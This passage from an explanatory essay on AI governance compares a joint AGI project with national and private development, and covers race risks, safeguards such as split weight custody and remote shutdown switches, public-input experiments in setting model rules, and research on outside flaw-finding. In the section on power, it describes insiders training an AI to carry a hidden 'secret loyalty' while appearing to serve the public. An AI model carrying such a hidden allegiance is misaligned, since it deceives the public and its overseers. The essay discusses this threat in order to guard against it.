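Belfield ranks the partnership above both private companies and a purely national project on five of seven qualities, including safety and resistance to misuse. A national project ranks first for security, and private companies rank first for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement.

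Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would leave AGI development to one or more private companies whose shares anyone in the world could buy, including rival governments, perhaps up to 20% for each country. The host government would make the safety rules and could forbid a product or halt development. In return, it would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom describes the result as a kind of dual veto, because the company and the government would both have significant power.

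Bostrom argues that this is fairer than an American national project, which would leave out 95.8% of humanity. On the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, he puts the national project at 0.96 and world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. But votes need not follow ownership. His example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If special shares were 1% of the total and all the others had one vote, their holders would have 91% of the votes.

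### Fewer rivals at home, more speed abroad

Merging the American projects should weaken the race between them, though perhaps by less than the earlier example of two labs under one owner suggests. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside one project can still compete, and that regulation could weaken a race between several companies without merging them.

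The effect on the US lead over China is harder to predict. Suppose the US is six months ahead, and pooling its chips would bring AGI forward by another six months. If China changed nothing, the lead would double to a year, and the project could spend much of that year on safety. If China merged its own developers in response and saved eight months, the US lead would be only four months. If spies then copied the weights, almost none of that lead would remain. Merging the US developers could also slow them down, through bureaucracy or the loss of competing ideas. And if Congress had funded the project to beat China, its leaders would find a pause hard to defend, however large their lead.

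Katzke and Futerman make the stronger objection that a national race to superintelligence could provoke an attack. Supporters of such a race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. If the rival believes this too, the project threatens its survival, which gives it a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the work is finished, or to steal the results. The race achieves little if the rival keeps up by spying, and the rival has more reason to attack if its spying fails.

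On this reasoning, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rival did not understand the danger, could not see how far the project had got, or expected to win. If the rival expected to win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. *The Manhattan Trap* also cites a war game in which players who fell behind regularly started military conflicts. Players risk nothing real, so this is weak evidence of how governments would act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

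The objection assumes that AI will give one country an overwhelming military lead. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, no country gains such a lead and nobody has much reason to bomb a data centre. The case for a crash programme then weakens too. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a national project justified on military grounds, and less to a joint project that rivals could inspect or join.

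An allied project might alarm rivals less than a purely American one. Belfield argues that a president could hardly persuade several governments and companies to prepare a surprise attack in secret, and that the project could show its risk assessments to an adversary. MacAskill's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China might be more willing to join later, though the US would still hold most of the votes.

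Katzke and Futerman would prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with checks on both sides. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The payoffs in their example make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races, so two of the numbers seem to be the wrong way round. With those swapped, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If it got 9 instead of 2 for racing alone, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain from racing alone.

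### One set of rules and fewer people to question them

Replacing several companies with a single project could reduce the total risk of catastrophe, even if that project were more dangerous than any one of the companies. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 23%, so a single project with a 20% chance would be slightly safer than the five together. The real advantage of a single project would be smaller, because developers use similar methods and may fail for similar reasons.

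A single project would lose one way of discovering its mistakes. Rival developers understand the technology and have a motive to expose each other's failures. They also publish safety research, partly to look more responsible than their competitors. If the only project were wrong about how to control its models, the people best able to notice might all work for it.

Secrecy would make this worse. Belfield blames it in part for several panics of the Cold War, including American fears of a "missile gap" and Soviet fears of falling behind in biological weapons. Few people could check whether these fears were justified, and the fears encouraged both sides to build more weapons. A single project could protect staff who report problems and set up internal teams to argue against its plans. These measures would help, but the project's own managers would decide how seriously to take them.

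### Pooling chips and staff

If the cost of training keeps rising, only a few organisations will be able to pay for it whatever governments do. Belfield projects a 2030 training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Governments could help by ordering chips years ahead and approving power stations quickly.

Pooling chips in one project would also speed up dangerous work. MacAskill accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly make that trade for a project with enough of a lead to pause and restart development. The trade is risky because the faster progress comes first, and the pause depends on what the project's leaders decide later.

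Public projects are also often slow. The F-35 programme, which Belfield uses as a model, became notorious for delays and overspending. Slowness isn't necessarily bad for safety, provided that nobody outside the project is moving faster. If outsiders overtook it, the project could no longer set the pace, and governments would have spent a great deal of money and still fallen behind.

### A better guard and a bigger target

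RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Only the top two are meant to stop a determined state, and in 2024 no company had reached the third level, according to Belfield. A government can take measures that companies find difficult, such as vetting staff and their families, making them work in windowless rooms and banning personal phones. Some good researchers would refuse to work under these conditions, and the work would go more slowly.

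A government could also impose or provide this protection at several companies. Forethought's researchers wrote in a 2024 note that they saw no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they added that they aren't security experts. A single project has fewer security systems to defend, but a very large one may have just as many buildings and employees. A single project is also a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and start earlier. Criminals would probably find the weights harder to steal, but China would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union even though it had a whole country's resources for security.

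Putting the whole project in one place also makes it easier to destroy. Data centres spread across several countries would survive an attack better, but they would be harder to guard against spies and less efficient for training.

### How a government could use the project to keep power

People who seize power usually need soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and some refuse. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of their work. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over everyone else in their own country.

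A government could use the project's AI to dominate other countries. A president could use it against opponents, courts and elections. A few people inside the project could also give the AI a *secret loyalty*, training it to serve them while it appeared to serve the public.

All of these are easier with only one project. Nobody else has a model of similar strength, and fewer independent experts could detect a secret loyalty. With no competitors forcing it to sell its best models, the project can keep them for itself. It would also work closely with the president's staff, who could not give the same attention to five separate companies. The wartime Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it after Roosevelt's death.

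Leaving development to private companies wouldn't necessarily prevent any of this. A chief executive could also plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and a government may be the only body strong enough to stop them. Belfield notes that four or five giant companies already controlled frontier development in 2024. Replacing them with a single project would still concentrate power much further, because separate companies can at least compete with and expose one another.

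Forethought's 2024 note concludes that centralising Western development is "probably net bad", mainly because of this danger, but calls the judgement very uncertain. The judgement depends partly on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which the authors put below 10%, lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could reasonably accept more political risk in return for a slower and more careful project.

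MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, tentatively favours an international project. He argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to turn authoritarian, because each member will insist on protection against the others. This argument is plausible for decisions that need the other founders' consent, but much weaker for the many decisions the US could take alone.

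### Which safeguard answers which danger

The costs in this table are rough guesses, because nobody has run such a project.

| Safeguard | Danger it answers best | How it could fail | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several countries must approve each deployment | One government turns the AI on other countries | The host calls a use "internal" and skips the vote | Weeks for each major decision |
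| Several countries hold parts of the weights | The host or a thief takes the stored model | The host already has the model running on its own chips | Little, unless members must unlock the model often |
| Other countries can switch off the data centres | The host seizes the whole project | The host disconnects the switch first | None until someone uses it |
| Legislators see the plans and control the money | A president uses the AI against domestic opponents | The president hides the plans or ignores the legislature | Little for briefings, months if they approve every run |
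| Independent experts search for secret loyalties | Insiders train the AI to serve them | The experts miss a well-hidden loyalty | Weeks of testing for each model |

Under MacAskill's plan, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. Because the rule counts countries rather than shares, six founders could unlock it without the United States. The US government would surely ask for a change. A harder problem is that chips need decrypted weights to run a model, so divided custody protects a model in storage far better than one already running in an American data centre.

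A remote switch could close part of that gap. In Bostrom's version, each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which shut down if too few messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to cause a shutdown, so no country could use the switch alone to blackmail the rest. Bostrom designed it to protect investors from a government that seized the company, but it would work equally well against a government that misused the AI. The switch would have to be hard to remove, since the host country controls the building.

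Legislative oversight is most useful early, while the project still needs money and its AI is too weak to replace the people who enforce the law. Later, a leader with a powerful AI might ignore the legislature. Forethought's 2024 note raises this problem for checks and balances in general and finds no convincing answer in existing plans. The physical safeguards would therefore have to be in place before the AI became very capable.

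Under Bostrom's dual veto, a president who wanted to misuse the AI would need the company's help, and a reckless company would need the government's permission. The protection disappears if the government and the company want the same thing, such as a large military contract.

Vetoes take time, and a project with a six-month lead that spent six weeks on each major decision could make only four before the lead was gone. Bostrom expects that very fast progress would leave many judgements to executives because rules could not keep up, so the project would face strong pressure to drop the vetoes just when they mattered most. Members could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on test results that would trigger a pause. They could also make stopping easier than starting, for example by requiring six founders to approve a deployment but letting any two demand a short halt. This would do little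 harm in an emergency, though members might abuse the power to halt work to win unrelated arguments.

### Several developers under one authority

Some of the benefits don't require a single project. Forethought's 2024 note suggests that several companies could continue to develop AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. They would then have common safety rules without one organisation owning all the strongest models. Alternatively, a central project could do only the pre-training and safety testing. It would keep the strongest model and share slightly weaker ones with several companies, which would adapt and sell them.

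Recent diplomacy is closer to the first of these than to an Intelsat. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They did not propose to build anything together. The United States, Britain and Japan, three of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, did not sign, and neither did China.

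MacAskill expects the US government to be more willing to accept a joint project if its leaders come to believe that AI is about to improve explosively. Its allies could then offer money and talent, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. But a government that believed this would also have more reason to keep control for itself and less time to negotiate a treaty.

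## Citizens' say in how a model behaves

Under most of these plans, ministers, officials or company directors would still decide how a model behaves. Some advocates want ordinary citizens to take part directly, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

The *rights argument* holds that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in it. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients who never used the model suffer. On this view, those patients were entitled to be heard before the model was released, even if they had nothing useful to tell the developer. The *outcomes argument* holds that wider input leads to safer decisions, because a large and varied group will think of harms that a few hundred engineers would miss. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, use both arguments and add that democratic decisions make power more legitimate.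 Only the outcomes argument implies that public participation improves safety, so someone could accept the rights argument and still expect participation to make models slightly more dangerous.

A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, shows when the outcomes argument should work. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a model is safe to release, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each person's chance is only 45%, that falls to about 16%. So a large group makes better decisions only if its members do better than chance and don't all make the same mistake, as they might after hearing the same misleading briefing.

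There is little solid evidence on outcomes. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that public input leads to better policy, and cites a claim by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that new ways of consulting citizens helped raise their trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But trust isn't the same as safety, and much else changed in Taiwan over those six years.

### How organisers collect the public's views

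In **online deliberation**, participants propose short statements and vote on each other's. The best-known tool is Polis. Organisers supply the first few sample statements, and participants answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to each one and can add their own. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows organisers which statements every group supports. Thousands of people can take part cheaply, but they never have to answer each other's objections.

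A **citizens' assembly** is smaller and slower. The organisers set a question and draw members by lot so that they resemble the population. Experts brief the members, who discuss the question over several meetings and agree on recommendations. For example, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries took part in a three-month panel on democracy, which also covered AI. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Rose also lists local examples, such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for assemblies to have a central place in international AI governance.

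**Company forums** use similar methods, but the company chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. Meta set up its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Rose, who worked at Meta at the time, says the forums have grown into a project in which several companies ask people around the world how to design AI.

A random sample of 1,000 people gives the public's current opinion to within about three percentage points. With 150 people, the margin is about eight points, so a vote of 80 to 70 in an assembly is weak evidence of how the whole country would vote. But the assembly gives a better idea of what people would think if they had time to study the question.

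### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write a model's rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

The experiment built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. The method uses the constitution much as Apertus uses its charter, except that the AI judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one.

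A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company could not track. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed many people who knew least about AI.

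Participants used a version of Polis that began with 21 sample statements. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.

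To choose among the 275, the researchers calculated a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had found two groups of voters, so the score of a statement was

share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 90% of A but only 30% of B like a statement. The statement has 70% support overall but scores only 0.27. A statement that 80% of each group likes scores 0.64. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among them was 0.723, which a statement would get if about 85% of each group liked it.

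This largely answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. But the score protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to put them in their own group. Disabled people scattered across both groups, for example, would not be protected.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept everything else the same, including the random seed.

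About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The models performed as follows:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
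| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two human ratings are Elo scores, which turn head-to-head choices into points. A gap of 22 points means raters chose one model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant. They also label the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it's unclear which model raters preferred.

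The clearest difference was in bias, meaning how often a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. The gap was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. The models also differed in manner. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. However, the public model seems to have declined to answer political opinion questions more often.

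The public's rules made the model somewhat fairer without visibly reducing its abilities. They did not measurably reduce accidents or misuse, and nobody tested their effect on dangerous skills such as hacking. The public contributed the priority it gave to the rule about disability, but Anthropic's staff could have written the same rule and trained the same model, so the experiment cannot show that the improvement came from consulting the public.

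The follow-up has been modest. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released. The company's current rules, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), list Anthropic researchers, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors. The acknowledgements thank colleagues and external reviewers but mention no public vote.

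### What became of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs

In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit parent announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners built tools for video discussions, public audits of models and new kinds of voting, among other things.

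Eight months later, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported what the teams had learned. Several found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI and enthusiastic about how models behaved, so an online sample could make a company's rules look more popular than they are. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that every policy its American participants produced, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But each session also included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them.

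The grants themselves changed no rules, but OpenAI published the teams' code and set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes that team's main exercise so far. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

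OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

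In a follow-up, OpenAI had participants rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, which shows how much people care as well as what they prefer. OpenAI still makes the decisions internally. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with internal testing, new products and safety policy.

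### How much power the companies handed over

Ovadya and colleagues propose six "democracy levels" for measuring how much of a decision an organisation has given away. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Here are the levels, applied to the release of a model:

| Level | Who would decide on a release | Actual cases, not all about AI |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | Ordinary practice |
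| L1 | The company, after hearing citizens' advice | Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's 2025 exercise, Meta's forums, the EU panel |
| L2 | Citizens, unless the company amends or vetoes their decision by a procedure fixed in advance | None of these |
| L3 | Citizens, with no veto if their decision is feasible | None of these |
| L4 | As L3, and the process starts automatically, for example whenever a test result passes a limit | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
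| L5 | Citizens, who also control when and how such processes run | None of these |

Ovadya and colleagues graded the Anthropic and Meta cases themselves. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also belongs at L1, because participants' preferences took effect only after the internal review approved them. The Democratic Inputs grants barely reached L1, since they produced more methods for consulting people than advice on particular rules. The European Commission says only that the EU panel's recommendations will "inform" its work.

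Anthropic could have reached L2 fairly easily by publishing, before the vote, its criteria for editing or rejecting statements. The same exercise would have reached L3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result.

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can bind itself to outside decisions, at least on whether a particular post stays up. The board's broader policy advice is not binding. Its members are experts, and Meta did not design it to represent the public. A high level therefore doesn't make a process democratic or wise. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, and warn that binding an organisation to a badly made decision can be risky.

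### A contested moral question

A user might ask a chatbot whether it would be wrong to help a dying relative end her life. The developer could have the model give an opinion, set out several views or decline to answer. No test can show which of these is right, and engineers have no special authority on the matter. A varied group of citizens can at least say which response people with different beliefs would consider fair.

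Public input may also help with safety here, because the user may be in danger. Participants' comments on one conversation suggested to an OpenAI researcher that people wanted the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. People who have supported a desperate friend may know things about such conversations that a developer doesn't.

A behavior that people prefer in a single conversation can be dangerous when millions of people use the same model. OpenAI rejected participants' preferences on tailored political content and erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, a news summary. In its own account, OpenAI explains its caution about political content by the risk that a permissive rule could allow manipulation on a mass scale. Participants were comparing four answers to one prompt, so they had no reason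 to consider that risk. If the fear was justified, the company's veto made the model safer than a binding vote would have. A better-designed exercise would have told participants about the risk and asked them again.

### A model that can break into computers

Suppose a developer has a model that finds unknown flaws in software and writes programs to exploit them. It could help defenders repair hospital systems or help criminals attack them. Whether to release it depends on how much it helps an unskilled attacker, whether its safeguards hold, and how fast hospitals can install repairs. Citizens chosen by lot have no advantage over specialists on any of these factual questions, and before a briefing their answers may be less accurate than random guesses.

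But somebody also has to make a value judgement about how much risk to hospitals is acceptable in return for better defence and a useful product. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, and patients can't opt out of the risk. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral reasons for handing over a decision are strongest when the decision does substantial harm to outsiders who have no reasonable way to avoid the harm, and this case is close to that. They list the safety thresholds for releasing a model among the decisions that might qualify.

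The rights argument is therefore stronger for the hacking model than for the moral question, since a user who dislikes a chatbot's opinions can often switch to another one. The outcomes argument is weaker for the hacking model, because that decision depends so much on technical facts. Companies have mostly consulted the public on decisions more like the moral question. The exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI concerned how a model should talk, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's changes to the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec, including those against helping to cause catastrophes.

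A citizens' assembly could set the acceptable risk before a model is trained, and independent testers could then judge whether the model stays below it. This would combine public values with expert knowledge. Rose describes a similar division, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts put them into practice. Setting the limit early also avoids delaying a release for a three-month assembly while rivals catch up. But testers may disagree in good faith about whether the risk is one in 100 or one in 10,000, and the choice of testers would then matter more than the limit the citizens set.

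Citizens may not be more cautious than companies. Rose cites polling in which nearly eight in ten Americans call AI regulation urgent, but OpenAI's participants wanted some of the company's rules loosened. People may worry about AI in general and still dislike limits on the assistant they use.

### Briefings, mandates and samples

**Lay participants lack technical knowledge.** Briefing them is the usual remedy, and it should help with a question like how much risk to hospitals is acceptable. But whoever chooses the briefers can steer the result. A company that wanted to release its hacking model could invite experts who trusted its safeguards. If those experts were wrong, all the members would probably make the same mistake. An outside organiser could instead let critics of the company choose half of the speakers. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the evidence that a model is dangerous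 may include working attacks that should not be shown to 150 members of the public. Rose would leave matters such as national security to experts, which would take much of the hacking decision away from the public.

**At L1, sponsors can ignore the results** and still advertise the consultation. A binding mandate, written into a company's charter or into law, prevents this if somebody can enforce it. The sponsor might still narrow the question, asking about the tone of a refusal when people wanted to discuss the model's release. It could also call an unwelcome decision infeasible, since even L3 excuses a company from doing the impossible. An outsider should therefore judge what is feasible.

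A mandate that let citizens stop or delay a release, but not order one, would be safer because the worst result of a mistake would be the loss of a useful product. A golden share involves the same trade-off. Directors who represent the public could serve a similar purpose, but they would be fewer and easier to lobby than the members of an assembly that meets once and disbands.

**Samples can be unrepresentative.** Making a sample larger doesn't help if it still leaves out the same groups. OpenAI's 2025 participants had to read English, and Anthropic's had to have some familiarity with generative AI. Several of the Democratic Inputs teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access, and speech-recognition software worked poorly for Filipino languages. Choosing participants at random from a population register, paying them and providing interpreters would reduce these problems,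 at a higher cost per person. If opinions do change from day to day, organisers should repeat a vote before anyone trains a model on the result.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want to apply these methods to the race itself. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. They compare the race to a stag hunt, the same kind of game as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and argue that the players need proof of each other's restraint from a third party they all trust. Evaluators who are engaged by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own limits would not convince a rival government.

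In the example of the two laboratories, trust could lead states that greatly feared a disaster to slow down, but not companies, so the proposal is more promising for states. The assembly would still need inspectors inside the data centres. The American and Chinese governments would both have to let them in and accept a body of randomly chosen people whom neither could control.

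## Why many outside examiners might find more flaws

A citizens' assembly can say how much risk is acceptable, but someone else has to find out how risky a model is. At present the developer's own testers do most of that work. Advocates of openness claim that, for a given model, a large and varied group of outsiders finds serious flaws that those testers miss, and that the developer then repairs them.

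Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called for outside experts to examine frontier models, partly because this would make risk assessments more rigorous. They also wrote that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, which is a reason to expect gaps in a developer's own tests.

The claim depends on five conditions:

1. *Access*: outsiders can examine enough of the model to notice the flaw.
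2. *Skill*: they recognise the flaw when they see it.
3. *Motive*: they have a reason to look, and to report what they find instead of exploiting it.
4. *A channel*: their reports reach someone who reads them, and sending one doesn't invite a lawsuit.
5. *Repair*: the developer is able to fix the flaw and willing to do so.

If any one of these fails completely, the other four achieve nothing.

Outside examiners may find more flaws because they are more motivated. In the experience of the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, a company's paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after its release (Anderson, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*). When Sky scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to subscribe, so they put a great deal of energy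 into breaking the scrambling.

People with a weaker motive may leave the work to each other. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's analysis of cases where security depends on everyone's combined effort. In these cases, each person does less than would be best for the group, although total effort still rises as more people join.

### Twenty insiders and a thousand outsiders

Suppose each of *n* examiners has a chance *p* of finding a given flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

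1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Examiners | Each person's chance | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 insiders | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 outsiders with equally good access | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 outsiders with poor access | 0.01% | 9.5% |

With equal access, the outsiders are almost certain to find a flaw that the insiders would probably miss. They do worse than the insiders if their access is poor, even with 50 times as many people. The two groups are equally likely to find the flaw when each outsider's chance is about 0.02%, a fiftieth of an insider's. So a developer gains almost nothing by doubling the number of outside testers if it also halves what each of them can see.

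The formula assumes that examiners succeed and fail independently, and real examiners don't. They may all write in English, or run the same published tests, or have learned the subject from the same few papers. If a share *b* of all flaws lies where nobody in the group looks, the chance of finding a flaw becomes

(1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ],

which can never exceed 1 − *b*. If *b* is 40%, a thousand outsiders find 60% of the flaws, and ten thousand people of the same kind would still find 60%. Now add only 100 people with a different background. They also overlook 40% of flaws, but which ones they overlook has nothing to do with the first group's habits. Together the two groups find about 75%. Once a group is large, variety adds more than numbers do.

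Anderson reports that after one person has tested a software program until it seems very reliable, a second tester will quickly find several new faults.

Official tests can have blind spots too. In 2010 Ben Smith and colleagues attacked two electronic health record systems, one proprietary and one open-source. According to *Publications*, the Rochester Institute of Technology's list of papers, they found ways to expose every user's login details and to let any user edit any patient's record. The test scripts of the most widely used certification scheme would have missed these common flaws. A regulator that gave every AI examiner the same checklist would also risk missing flaws, however many examiners it hired.

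### Openness also helps attackers

The same reasoning applies to people looking for flaws to exploit. In 2002 Anderson proved that, in an ideal case, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally.

His proof uses a standard model of testing, in which testers find the most obvious faults first and then take longer to find each new one. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the system fails at a rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with.

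Suppose testers have spent 10,000 hours on an open program, and an attacker would now need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw that they missed. If the program had been closed, and this made every flaw five times as hard to find, the testers' 10,000 hours would have achieved only as much as 2,000 hours with the code. That leaves more flaws for the attacker. But the attacker can't see the code either, so finding one takes five times 2,000 hours, which is 10,000 again. (If the attacker steals the code, it takes only 2,000.)

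The result holds only if there are many independent flaws, people discover them at random, and the developer fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson did not think real systems meet these conditions. He wanted people to stop arguing about openness in general and look at what upsets the balance in each case.

Slow repair tips the balance between attackers and defenders in the attackers' favour. IBM used to fix a fault in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes a company that had nine months' notice before his team published a flaw, and spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson also found that makers of security products often kept quiet about faults until publicity forced them to act.

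A very large number of rare flaws also favours attackers. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would turn up only once in a billion hours of testing, an attacker who needs just one will find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours removes only about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw was among them is roughly 0.1%. Language models may be closer to this case than most programs, because people can word a harmful request in an enormous number of ways.

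### What happened with software

The claim that many outside examiners might find more flaws began with free software. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this Linus' Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) quotes a fuller version, in which Raymond added that the fix would be obvious to someone.

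Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the law on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were about 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) as files that fewer had changed. In Meneely's later data, 44.4% of the files changed by many developers had a vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The pair also found a weaker form of this pattern in the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

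This finding is weak evidence about outside examiners, though it looks bad for Linus' Law. The researchers counted people who changed a file, not people who read it, and every change can add a mistake. Complicated files probably also have both more developers and more flaws.

A later study by Meneely and colleagues is more relevant because it counted reviewers. It covered 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review vulnerability fixes, according to the abstract on RIT's list. Developers may well ask for more reviewers when a change looks risky, so the study doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm, but it does suggest that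 reviewers' skill matters more than their number.

**Do flaws run out?** If examination works, an old program should slowly become safer. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed OpenBSD, a free operating system, for seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported, 62% were already in the code when the study began, and these old flaws were reported less often as time passed. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable, though newer code was not necessarily better than older code.

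The data in Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* were less encouraging. They did not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, however many its developers fix. Rescorla also argued that if there are so many flaws that fixing one makes little difference, publishing a flaw may do net harm, because anybody who has not installed the fix becomes an easy target. Anderson calls this argument disturbing.

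OpenBSD is good evidence that repeated examination can reduce the number of flaws left in at least some programs. It is weaker evidence that examination by outsiders does this, because OpenBSD's own developers are known for searching their code for security problems.

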